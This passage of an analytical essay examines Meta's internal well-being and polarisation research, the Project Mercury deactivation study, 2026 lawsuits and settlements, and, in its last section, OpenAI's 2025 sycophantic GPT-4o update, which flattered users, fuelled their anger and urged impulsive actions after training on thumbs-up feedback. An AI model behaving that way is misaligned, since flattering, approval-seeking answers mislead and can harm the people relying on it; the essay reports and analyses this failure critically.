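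The fall in polarisation was in people's views on policy, which moved closer together. Their dislike of the other party did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Those who left Facebook also spent 15% less time on the news, so some of the fall in polarisation may have come from being less informed.

Some of the study's findings favor Facebook. The effects on well-being were far smaller than the economists would have estimated by comparing heavy users with light ones, so the company was right to be suspicious of correlations. The median person wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. After four weeks without it, people lowered their price for another month by up to 14%, so they still valued it highly. But about 80% of them agreed that the break had been good for them, and several weeks later they reported using the app 22% less than the comparison group did.

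The economists found little evidence that people who often commented and posted gained less from leaving Facebook than people who only scrolled. This counts against Zuckerberg's argument for the 2018 ranking change, which was that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with friends.

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Facebook designed its own deactivation experiment, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in a lawsuit against Meta and other social media companies. The brief quotes internal documents that were not public when the lawyers filed it. Its claims about the experiment's design, the results and the reasons for stopping it are therefore allegations, supported by quotations that the plaintiffs chose.

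According to the brief, Facebook planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who kept using them. The company would combine surveys, its own logs and data on what people did on their phones. Staff wanted to learn about well-being, polarisation, news and daily social life. They called the study one of the company's first attempts to measure cause and effect in people's lives, and one document described the design as "of much higher quality" than outside work.

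The company ran a pilot first. Slides from September 2020 reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs' summary gives no sample size, effect size or margin of error, so it doesn't show whether the effect was larger or smaller than in the 2018 experiment.

Facebook then stopped the project, saying internally that participants' answers reflected "the existing media narrative around the company". Nick Clegg questioned whether media conditioning could explain the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". A third worried that if bad results went unpublished and then leaked, Facebook would look like a tobacco company that had known cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

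Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta considered the pilot flawed because it had failed to remove participants' expectations about Facebook. Stone also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

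The plaintiffs contrast the pilot with written answers that Facebook gave the Senate in December 2020. Senators had asked whether the company could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with depression or anxiety, and it answered no. The pilot makes that answer look evasive but does not prove it false, because the senators asked about teenage girls and the quoted result is about people in general.

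In the same month as the pilot slides, Facebook began deactivating thousands of accounts for a much bigger trial with outside academics, who asked participants about happiness, depression and anxiety. The agreement did not allow Facebook to block publication. The trial was mainly about politics, and the results on mood came out only in April 2025. Still, it complicates the charge that Facebook buried the subject, because a company determined to keep anyone from learning what happens when people leave Facebook would hardly have agreed to it.

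### Expectation effects

Participants in a deactivation experiment know whether they have left Facebook, so researchers can't use a placebo to separate the effect of leaving from the effect of expecting to feel better. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may feel better after leaving because they expect to. They may also give the answer they think the researchers want.

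In outline:

reported improvement = effect of being off Facebook + effect of expecting to benefit

The pilot measured only the left-hand side, so Meta's objection is serious. Facebook's researchers also had an interest in it beyond public relations. *Mindsets Matter*, a paper on the company's research site, examines whether people's belief that Facebook is good or bad for them is related to how they feel.

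The employee who called the effect causal was also right, in a limited sense. If Facebook assigned people at random and the difference was too large to be luck, asking them to leave caused them to report less social comparison. The pilot could not show whether they felt better because they no longer saw other people's holidays and bodies or because they expected leaving to help.

But the objection is a weak reason for stopping the research. Every deactivation study has this problem, and Facebook's researchers must have known when they designed theirs that participants would notice they had left. The company could have asked people beforehand whether they thought Facebook was bad for them, then checked whether those who thought it harmless also improved. It could also have had the comparison group leave for a shorter time. Researchers normally respond to a possible flaw in an unwelcome result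 by running a better study, but according to the plaintiffs, Facebook did not.

### Six weeks off in 2020

The academics' trial was in effect the better version. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all U.S. adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered 27% of each group $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore went through a deactivation and knew that they were in a study about it.

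Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged over the separate questions, the Facebook effect is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". It was about a fifth as large as the effect of an average psychological treatment. The Instagram effect might be due to chance, because it missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

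Expectations could still account for part of this, because people may expect more from six weeks off than from one, and Allcott and colleagues wrote that they could not rule it out. But the results don't fit that explanation very well. Facebook's effect came mostly from people over 35, who had no obvious reason to expect more from quitting than younger people did. Instagram's came mostly from women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111. Those women may have read that Instagram was bad for young women, although they answered the last survey ten months before the Journal published its article on teenage girls. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned them in advance.

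Seven earlier experiments had found an average effect of 0.11, nearly twice the Facebook figure. Expectations may have inflated those results, or small studies with striking findings may have been more likely to be published. Meta was probably right that expectations made the Mercury pilot look worse for Facebook, but probably wrong if it meant that they explained the entire result.

The result for young women is also the closest thing to an experimental test of what girls had told Instagram's researchers. It supports the girls' accounts only partly, because nobody in the trial was under 18. Phone data showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the trial in effect compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube. Girls in Instagram's focus groups had similarly said that comparing themselves with others was worse on Instagram than on TikTok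 or Snapchat.

The same average can also come from very different individual effects. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations might mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 6% of people improved a lot, by a whole standard deviation, and the others not at all. The researchers found no significant difference between people who started out in a good emotional state and those who started out in a bad one. This counts somewhat against a small, badly affected minority, although splitting people into two halves is a crude way to look for one.

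### Changing the feed instead of leaving

The 2020 trial belonged to a larger partnership between Facebook and outside academics. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and chose 15 colleagues to join them. They took no pay from the company and had the final say on the analysis and the text. Meta introduced the first four papers in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) and said 16 were to come. Iyer had counted six papers by May 2025.

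Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to watch over the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and transparent. He also said that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Some of the academics had wanted to invent new changes to the feed that might reduce polarisation, but Meta was not willing, according to an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. So the proposals that integrity staff had fought over, such as removing downstream MSI or limiting the influence of hyperactive users, were not among the three feed experiments. Instead the researchers made simpler and mostly cruder changes for about three months around the election:

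| Change to the feed | What people saw on Facebook | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, without ranking | Almost half as much uncivil content; over two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources | None that was significant |
| No reshared posts | Less political news and less from untrustworthy sources | None that was significant |
| About a third less from politically like-minded sources | Less uncivil content and misinformation | None measurable on eight attitudes |

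The experiments mostly supported integrity staff's belief that ranking and reshares put more harmful posts in front of people. Reshares carried untrustworthy news, and ranking favoured uncivil posts, although it also showed people less from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. The experiments found no sign that ranking or reshares were making Americans more hostile to one another, although many people inside and outside the company believed they were. People who saw no reshares for three months were no less polarised, no surer that the election was legitimate and no less supportive of political violence.

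The reshare experiment also measured how the kind of change that Zuckerberg had resisted affected time spent on Facebook. Participants with an ordinary feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, and those without reshares spent 64% more, which is a drop of about 5% (1.64/1.73). Integrity staff had asked for something much milder than abolishing reshares, so their proposals would probably have reduced time by less than that, though the effect on comments and shares could have been larger. Participants who saw no reshares also knew less about the news.

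A fourth paper involved no experiment but is relevant to the quarrels with Kaplan's policy team. The researchers tracked political news among 208 million American adults on Facebook and found that most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences, as integrity staff had said since 2016. The paper relied partly on ratings by Facebook's fact-checking partners, which many conservatives distrusted, so it would not have persuaded everyone.

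Leaving the platform reduced polarisation no more than changing the feed did. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that six weeks off Facebook or Instagram had little or no effect on people's political views, their dislike of the other party or their beliefs about election fraud. It also found that people took part in politics less, mainly online, and that those who left Facebook knew less general news and were perhaps less inclined to believe misinformation.

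This is hard to reconcile with the fall in polarisation in 2018. The 2020 comparison group also left Facebook for a week, which might have hidden a little of the effect. People may also have heard so much about the presidential race from television and conversation that Facebook made no difference, or the 2018 result may have been partly luck. The 2020 trial was many times larger, so it deserves more weight, at least for presidential elections.

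### The emergency measures

The three feed experiments overlapped with Facebook's break-glass measures. The experiment on like-minded sources ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the others covered roughly the same period. The virality circuit breaker was on for about two-thirds of that time, and the extra weight for high-quality news for over a third. Both measures changed how Facebook ranked posts, so they would have improved the ordinary feed but done little for people who saw the newest posts first.

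Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues made this objection in *Science* in September 2024. They argued that the emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the comparison group, so readers of the chronological-feed study might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protected people from misinformation.

The study still assigned users to feeds at random, so it remains a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn. The researchers had also warned that three months might be too short and that results might differ outside the United States. But the figure of two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources is hard to apply to other periods. The objection also weakens the findings on polarisation, though less. If the normal feed showed much more angry content than the one people saw that autumn, as integrity staff believed, then the experiments tested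 the removal of a feed in which Facebook had already reduced such content.

The deactivation trial is less exposed to this problem because it ended just after election day, before the change to news quality. The estimated effect of deactivation on polarisation was still close to zero.

A more recent experiment, on X (formerly Twitter), came closer to what integrity staff had proposed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users and gave them a browser extension that reordered their feeds. For some people it raised posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and for others it lowered them. Within ten days, participants' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was modest, and nobody knows how long it lasted. But it suggests that the 2020 experiments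 may have found no such effect because they changed the feed indiscriminately, removing jokes and fundraisers along with the abuse.

### Harms that trials on individuals miss

Experiments that change individual users' feeds for a few months cannot measure some of what worried Facebook's staff. The Polish and Spanish parties complained that ranking rewarded attacks on opponents. A party writes for its whole audience, so it will not soften its tone because a few thousand Americans have stopped seeing reshares. BuzzFeed had the same incentive when it chose its headlines. Iyer notes that those few thousand people also kept reading posts by friends whose feeds Facebook still ranked by predicted engagement. If ranking had made politics nastier everywhere, both groups in the experiment would have been affected, and the measured difference between them would have been near zero.

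Averages are also a poor guide to rare events. A trial could show no change in the typical user's attitudes while a few hundred people organised something dangerous. For example, a few very active inviters did much to build the Stop the Steal groups. The null results on polarisation therefore do not rule out that Facebook contributed to the riot at the Capitol, or to the violence that staff feared in countries with weaker institutions.

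Nearly all of the large trials come from the United States. Researchers at New York University want to change that with a global trial of using social media less. A December 2025 working paper, listed in *Deactivation Experiment* from the university's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes the plan, which follows pilots with 894 people in three countries. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the 2020 feed experiments cannot be repeated, because Facebook and Instagram have changed too much and Meta no longer has the same reasons to cooperate.

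Testing the worry about incentives would require changing the ranking for whole towns or countries at once, so that politicians and publishers noticed and adapted. Facebook came close when it demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. But it had picked those countries because they were in danger, and two countries are too few to separate the effect of the change from everything else happening there.

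## Court records since 2021 and the later course of research at Meta

Since Haugen's disclosures, lawsuits have become a main source of new information about Meta's research. They have also made that research riskier for the company to have, because lawyers use it to argue that executives knew about harms they played down.

### How findings became evidence

In October 2023 a coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in California. The states claimed it had misled the public about the risks Instagram and Facebook posed to young people and had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta's internal research mattered mostly to the first claim. Stanford Law School's *What's at Stake in the Meta Trial* advised readers to watch for "daylight" between what employees said internally and what the company told the public.

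Meta broke no law by finding that Instagram makes some girls feel worse, but if an executive later says that the app's effect is probably small, the states can argue that he knew otherwise. Focusing on Meta's own statements also helped the states with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. Stanford expected Meta to reply that it couldn't have lied about addiction because "social media addiction" is not a recognised condition. Meta may be right about the term, but its staff tracked what they called "problematic use", and a public statement about that could mislead people whatever doctors call it.

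Plaintiffs quoted a warning to Zuckerberg in a court filing, parts of which became public in March 2023. According to Gulf News' *Meta defunded mental health team, unsealed court filing says*, he was warned that the company was "not on track to succeed for our core well-being topics", which included bullying and suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta defunded its mental health team instead of dealing with the problems. If they described the message correctly, it is useful evidence because it went to Zuckerberg himself. Its author was apparently worried about regulators and critics as well as users.

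School districts brought similar claims. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reported that their November 2025 filings included the allegations about Project Mercury, Facebook's abandoned deactivation study. In a letter asking Meta about the filings, Senators Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley cited an allegation that interactions between adults and children were 38 times as common on Instagram as on Facebook Messenger. This ratio is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. Some difference was to be expected, because people on Instagram often follow strangers, while Messenger is mainly for people who already know each other. But a ratio of 38 is large enough that Meta should have investigated it, and the senators asked the company to explain in detail if the figure was wrong.

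These suits are about children, so they have revealed much more about Instagram than about Civic Integrity or the disputes over political posts.

### The verdicts of 2026

Two juries found against Meta in the same week of March 2026, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. Several other cases followed:

- **Los Angeles:** On 25 March a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. According to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, the trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million award. Meta appealed in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported.
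- **New Mexico:** The state won its child-safety case on 24 March. The case ended in August with a $942 million penalty and an order to make significant changes to Facebook and Instagram.
- **Tennessee:** A state trial was under way in August when Tennessee joined the multistate settlement, so its jury apparently never reached a verdict.
- **A teenager's case:** Meta settled with her in October, partway through the trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

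In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found in October that Meta had misled consumers about privacy, and the company now faces an order to pay $25 billion, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026). That case is not about the research on teenagers, so its far larger total does not belong with the child-safety penalties.

The $6 million award is trivial for companies of this size. But the campaign group EPIC counts thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts. Awards of the same size in 2,000 of them would total $12 billion.

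The Los Angeles verdict concerned one person, so it does not conflict with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, and it cannot show how many other users Instagram has harmed.

### The Oakland trial and settlement

The states' federal case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, with the other 25 states in the suit to follow. According to Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026), California's lawyer Megan O'Neill told jurors they would see a Meta study titled "The young ones are the best ones". A title that sounds damning can be a poor guide to a study, as the slide about one in three teenage girls showed. O'Neill also alleged that when Meta found a child under 13 on Facebook, it disabled that account but left the child's connected Instagram account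 open. Jurors could have assessed that claim without interpreting any research.

Kerr (2026) reported in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* the states' broader charge that Meta had hidden findings that Instagram was addictive for teenagers. Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt denied that the company had deceived anyone and said much of the case was about government lawyers who would have made the improvements a little differently.

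Meta and the states settled in the second week of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement on 26 August. Meta agreed to pay a very large sum but denied the states' claims and admitted no liability, so those claims remain allegations.

Reports of the settlement give different numbers of states because the federal suit involved 29 states, while the settlement also covers states that had not joined that suit. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) gives the full count as 47 states plus the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, 51 in total. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are missing from the list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

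The sums also differ. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added them up from the exhibits to the agreement:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| Complaints about Facebook data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion | None |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.075 billion | None |
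| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

The maximum is therefore about $17.2 billion. The attorneys general announced $12.1 billion guaranteed and up to $17.1 billion in all, which matches the table without the legal costs. Meta put the total at about $18 billion, which PPC Land could not reproduce from the exhibits. Meta owes the conditional $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits on teenagers' use and a further condition about competitors' payments is met.

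Even the guaranteed part, $12.2 billion, is the largest penalty yet tied to this research. But it equals less than three weeks of Meta's advertising revenue, which was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta has ten years to pay most of it.

The product changes may matter more. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day across its apps, excluding messaging and long videos, and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. It must also offer them a chronological feed of accounts they follow and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

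Two of the settlement's terms resemble ideas that Instagram's staff had worked on years earlier. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, as Instagram did in its 2019 test. It must also stop teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, though it may keep filters that turn them into animals or fictional characters, much like the "fun" filters that Instagram's researchers had wanted to promote. Neither change is certain to help much. Hiding like counts did little in the 2019 test, although users in that test could still see the likes on their own posts, and the settlement requires Meta to hide those from teenagers by default too.

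### What changed after the leak

Zuckerberg began to reconsider the research long before any of these trials. On 15 September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal published its article on teenage girls, he emailed senior executives that events had made him consider "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". New Mexico obtained the email for its child-safety case, and The Verge reported it in an article that Digitpatrox reposted as *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*.

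He argued that Facebook got more criticism than its competitors because it looked for problems and they did not. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote, adding that this had worked surprisingly well for Apple. He thought YouTube deliberately ignored its problems. In his view, Facebook deserved praise for its research, but the press used the results to accuse it of not doing enough.

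9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* objected that the comparison with Apple made little sense because Apple does not run a social network. That criticism of the example is fair, but Zuckerberg could have made the same point with YouTube alone. The headline also goes further than his email, in which he wondered about changing the company's approach but did not order cuts.

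His executives mostly wanted the work to continue. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to issues clearly correlated with use of the company's products. That limit would be hard to apply, because it usually takes research to find out whether there is a correlation. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed with Olivan and thought internal research was important for making a good product.

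Guy Rosen then set out options ranging from bringing researchers on sensitive subjects into a central group and controlling access to their work, to disbanding those teams and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives chose to centralise. Adam Mosseri objected to plans to announce this after his upcoming testimony to Congress because it would look as though he had been hiding something, and the company announced it beforehand.

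The emails favour Meta on one point, since executives considered getting rid of the teams and decided against it. But tighter access had drawbacks, because when fewer colleagues can see a study, fewer can catch its mistakes or notice that it applies to their own product, and a manager can ignore it more easily.

In 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, a group of more than 20 people, including ethicists, who examined ethical concerns about its products. For example, they had advised against a race filter in Facebook Dating. According to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*, Meta said that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company and that this work would be more "issue-specific". Facebook had given a similar assurance when it broke up Civic Integrity. But Responsible Innovation mainly gave advice on products, so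 its end is weak evidence about research on harm. Meta may also have disbanded the team partly to save money, as it was losing about $1 billion a month on virtual reality.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, told The Verge that the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to build protections such as special accounts for teenagers. The best way to find out whether Meta did less research after the leak would be to compare the number of studies before and after it, but nobody outside the company has that count.

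### Lawyers and the researchers

Some former employees say the greater change was in what researchers could ask and write down. Jason Sattizahn worked at the company from 2018 to 2024, first on products such as Facebook Marketplace and later on virtual reality. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), he testified in New Mexico that Meta had assigned him a lawyer who was present "at every single stage of research" and had the final word. He told jurors in Tennessee that the company had asked him during a trip to Germany to delete data from surveys of families about child sexual exploitation.

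Meta did not directly confirm or dispute the German episode. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said privacy laws require a company to delete data about children under 13 that it collected without a parent's consent. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn (2025) replied that those laws apply only if a researcher collects data directly from such children or records information that identifies them, and that his team had done neither. Lever also said Meta stood by its research team and was dismayed by "mischaracterizations" of its work. Savage (2025), another former researcher, replied in separate written answers that "we are the research team in question and we are not mischaracterizing."

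Whether Meta was justified in deleting the notes depends largely on what they contained. A parent describing what happened to a son could easily have mentioned his name, which would have given Meta a reason to remove at least the name. Removing the whole description would be much harder to justify. Sattizahn says the data are gone, so outsiders may never be able to check what the notes said.

It is normal for a company's lawyers to review research on children, for instance to make sure that parents have agreed to it. The dispute is over whether Meta's lawyers went further and changed the findings. Evidence on this is hard to get because of attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep its communications with lawyers confidential if their purpose was legal advice. Judges have drawn the line in different places:

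- In Washington, D.C., Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had advised employees to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of studies on teenagers' mental health to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that privilege did not protect the advice. Meta disagreed and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.
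- In May 2026 a federal magistrate, Peter Kang, ruled that privilege did cover messages in which lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck. The states had argued that the messages fell under an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud, and he rejected this. But he ordered Meta to hand over the original deck, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported.
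- In August, Gonzalez Rogers said that a lawyer's comments on research still in progress were mainly business advice and that privilege did not protect them. She offered an example, described in Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). If a lawyer's confidential advice turns report A into report A1, the advice may stay secret, but a witness can still tell the jury what was in A.

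Her example and Kang's order are both sensible ways to handle the problem. A court can compare the two versions and see what disappeared without reading the lawyer's messages, though it may not learn why.

Gonzalez Rogers criticized both sides. She said one Meta lawyer had wrongly claimed privilege and should "go take an ethics course". But she ruled that one disputed document was entirely legal opinion, and she barred Sattizahn from making general claims about how Meta handled privilege, because he had not been senior or worked there long. She doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. She noted that Béjar, who had worked on Instagram, had not said that anyone asked him to change his research.

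Meta's record-keeping gave her other reasons for concern. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that, months after the deadline for gathering evidence, the company released more than 73,841 documents it had listed as privileged. The plaintiffs said they would seek penalties. The delay left them less time to use the material, though a large case can produce honest mistakes, and lawyers who are unsure about a document usually withhold it at first. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers again raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege when she approved the settlement.

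More unredacted documents came out in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that Meta had rebuffed employees who wanted to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. The company had also set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, who blames social media for a decline in young people's mental health.

O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, quotes frustrated researchers asking whether lawyers would approve a study that "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". O'Connor, a professor who has published research comparing technology companies with tobacco firms, reads the exchange as proof that the lawyers feared what the studies might find. That is the most natural reading, but the question may have been sarcastic, and without the lawyers' answer it proves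 only that staff believed the lawyers were blocking unwelcome questions. She also quotes plans to shape a review by the National Academies of Sciences and, if that failed, to work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". Integrity staff had spent years trying to evaluate and change product features.

The notes about Haidt call for more caution, because meeting notes can record a plan that nobody carried out. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, writes that one executive hoped to get a critical article from someone who was presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman says nobody from the company ever contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who disagrees with Haidt, says Meta never approached her to shape her public statements. Heer worries that the notes will make honest criticism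 of Haidt's research look bought.

### The price of knowing

A senior Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because the 2021 leak had taught him that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He had some grounds for this, since people did misread the one-in-three slide and other figures from the Instagram research. But those mistakes spread partly because readers had a slide and no description of the method. By the time Facebook published its annotations, most people had already formed an opinion. If the company had released the studies itself, with their methods, it could have addressed the most obvious misreadings in advance.

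The lawsuits raise a more serious objection to disclosure, which is that a company may decide not to do the research at all. Suppose executives suspect that a feature harms some teenagers, and expect these costs, which are invented:

| What the company does | Expected liability | Cost of the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never studies the feature | $100 million | None | $100 million |
| Studies it, confirms the harm and fixes it | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |
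| Studies it, confirms the harm and does nothing | $500 million | None | $500 million |

In this example, the study is worth doing because the fix is cheap. If the fix cost $300 million, a company that did the study would face at least $320 million in costs, while one that didn't would face $100 million. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid studying a harm when it is most expensive to fix, which is often when the public most needs the answer. The example leaves out executives' consciences and the chance that a study will find no harm, either of which might persuade a company to do the study anyway.

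Critics of the lawsuits can reasonably cite Zuckerberg's email as a sign of this incentive. But he was responding to bad press, and Facebook had stopped Project Mercury a year before the leak, so court cases cannot be the whole explanation. Without the lawsuits, the public would also know much less about Mercury and about the lawyers' part in Meta's research.

The law also does not punish knowledge by itself. The states accused Meta of saying one thing in public while knowing another, and that accusation would have been much harder to make against a company that published its findings. The Los Angeles jury held YouTube liable too, which weakens the argument that a company is safer not knowing. If Zuckerberg was right that YouTube avoided looking, this did not protect it from liability. A rival's lawyers could still conclude that the company with the best research paid the most, since no other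 platform has agreed to pay the states anything like the amount Meta did.

Lawmakers could reduce this incentive, for example by requiring large platforms to test for particular harms, or by having outsiders run the tests with the company's data. The settlement does a little of this. Meta must pay for accredited testers to check how accurately it estimates users' ages, and give an independent auditor yearly data on how well it detects teenagers' extra accounts. It must also report how teenagers respond to the pauses that interrupt long sessions. The auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

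California's list of the terms does not include a duty to study teenagers' mental health or publish internal research. The auditor should be able to tell the states whether the pauses get teenagers to put down their phones, but Meta does not appear to have promised to find out whether doing so makes them feel better.

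## Safety teams and unwelcome findings at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Leaks and lawsuits have exposed thousands of pages of Facebook's research, but outsiders have seen far fewer internal documents from the companies building the most capable AI models. Most of what outsiders know about these companies comes from the companies' own posts, departing staff and anonymous sources, so it is easy to read too much into a resignation or a reorganisation. A company can close a safety team without hiding its findings, or hide findings and keep the team. It therefore helps to ask the same questions about AI developers as about Facebook, starting with whether anyone had found something unwelcome.

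### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The case closest to Facebook's ranking disputes is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

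The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI builds the rating from several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In outline:

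reward = w₁ × main signal + w₂ × user feedback

Suppose someone asks a model about a poor business plan. The main signal gives honest criticism 0.8 and warm praise 0.6, while users' feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours criticism. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and users' feedback 0.4, criticism scores 0.68 and praise scores 0.72, so training favours praise. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believed that something similar had happened. It thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

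OpenAI then ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, ran safety tests, and finally gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. None of these checks was designed to catch sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

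The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It published the post-mortem on 2 May.

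The testers' unwelcome finding was only an impression that the update was slightly off, but it reached the people deciding on the launch, and they overruled it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought overruling it was the biggest mistake. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. If testers feel this way about half of all updates, and most of those turn out fine, the feeling is weak evidence. OpenAI did not give figures on how often its testers had doubts.

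A better reason to distrust the launch decision is that the A/B test was not independent of the model's training. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage. The company had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. The test could not show whether the answers users liked were good for them, particularly if the harm took weeks to develop, as emotional reliance might.

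Facebook had made a similar mistake when it gave points for comments and reshares, which also treated a quick reaction as a sign of value. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, while Facebook took until 2020 to broadly correct its 2018 ranking change. But OpenAI had little choice, because anyone who received absurd praise could take a screenshot, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the update. Facebook users, by contrast, could not see why a post had appeared in their feed.

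OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This is nearly the opposite of Zuckerberg's condition for ranking changes. Outsiders will be able to judge the promise when OpenAI delays a model that users like because of its own testers' objections.

OpenAI's post-mortem is unusually frank, but it is still the company's own account. It doesn't give the size of the model's lead in the A/B test or name the people who approved the launch. It attributes everything to "we", whereas Anna Stepanov's leaked memo recorded Zuckerberg's decision on downstream MSI.

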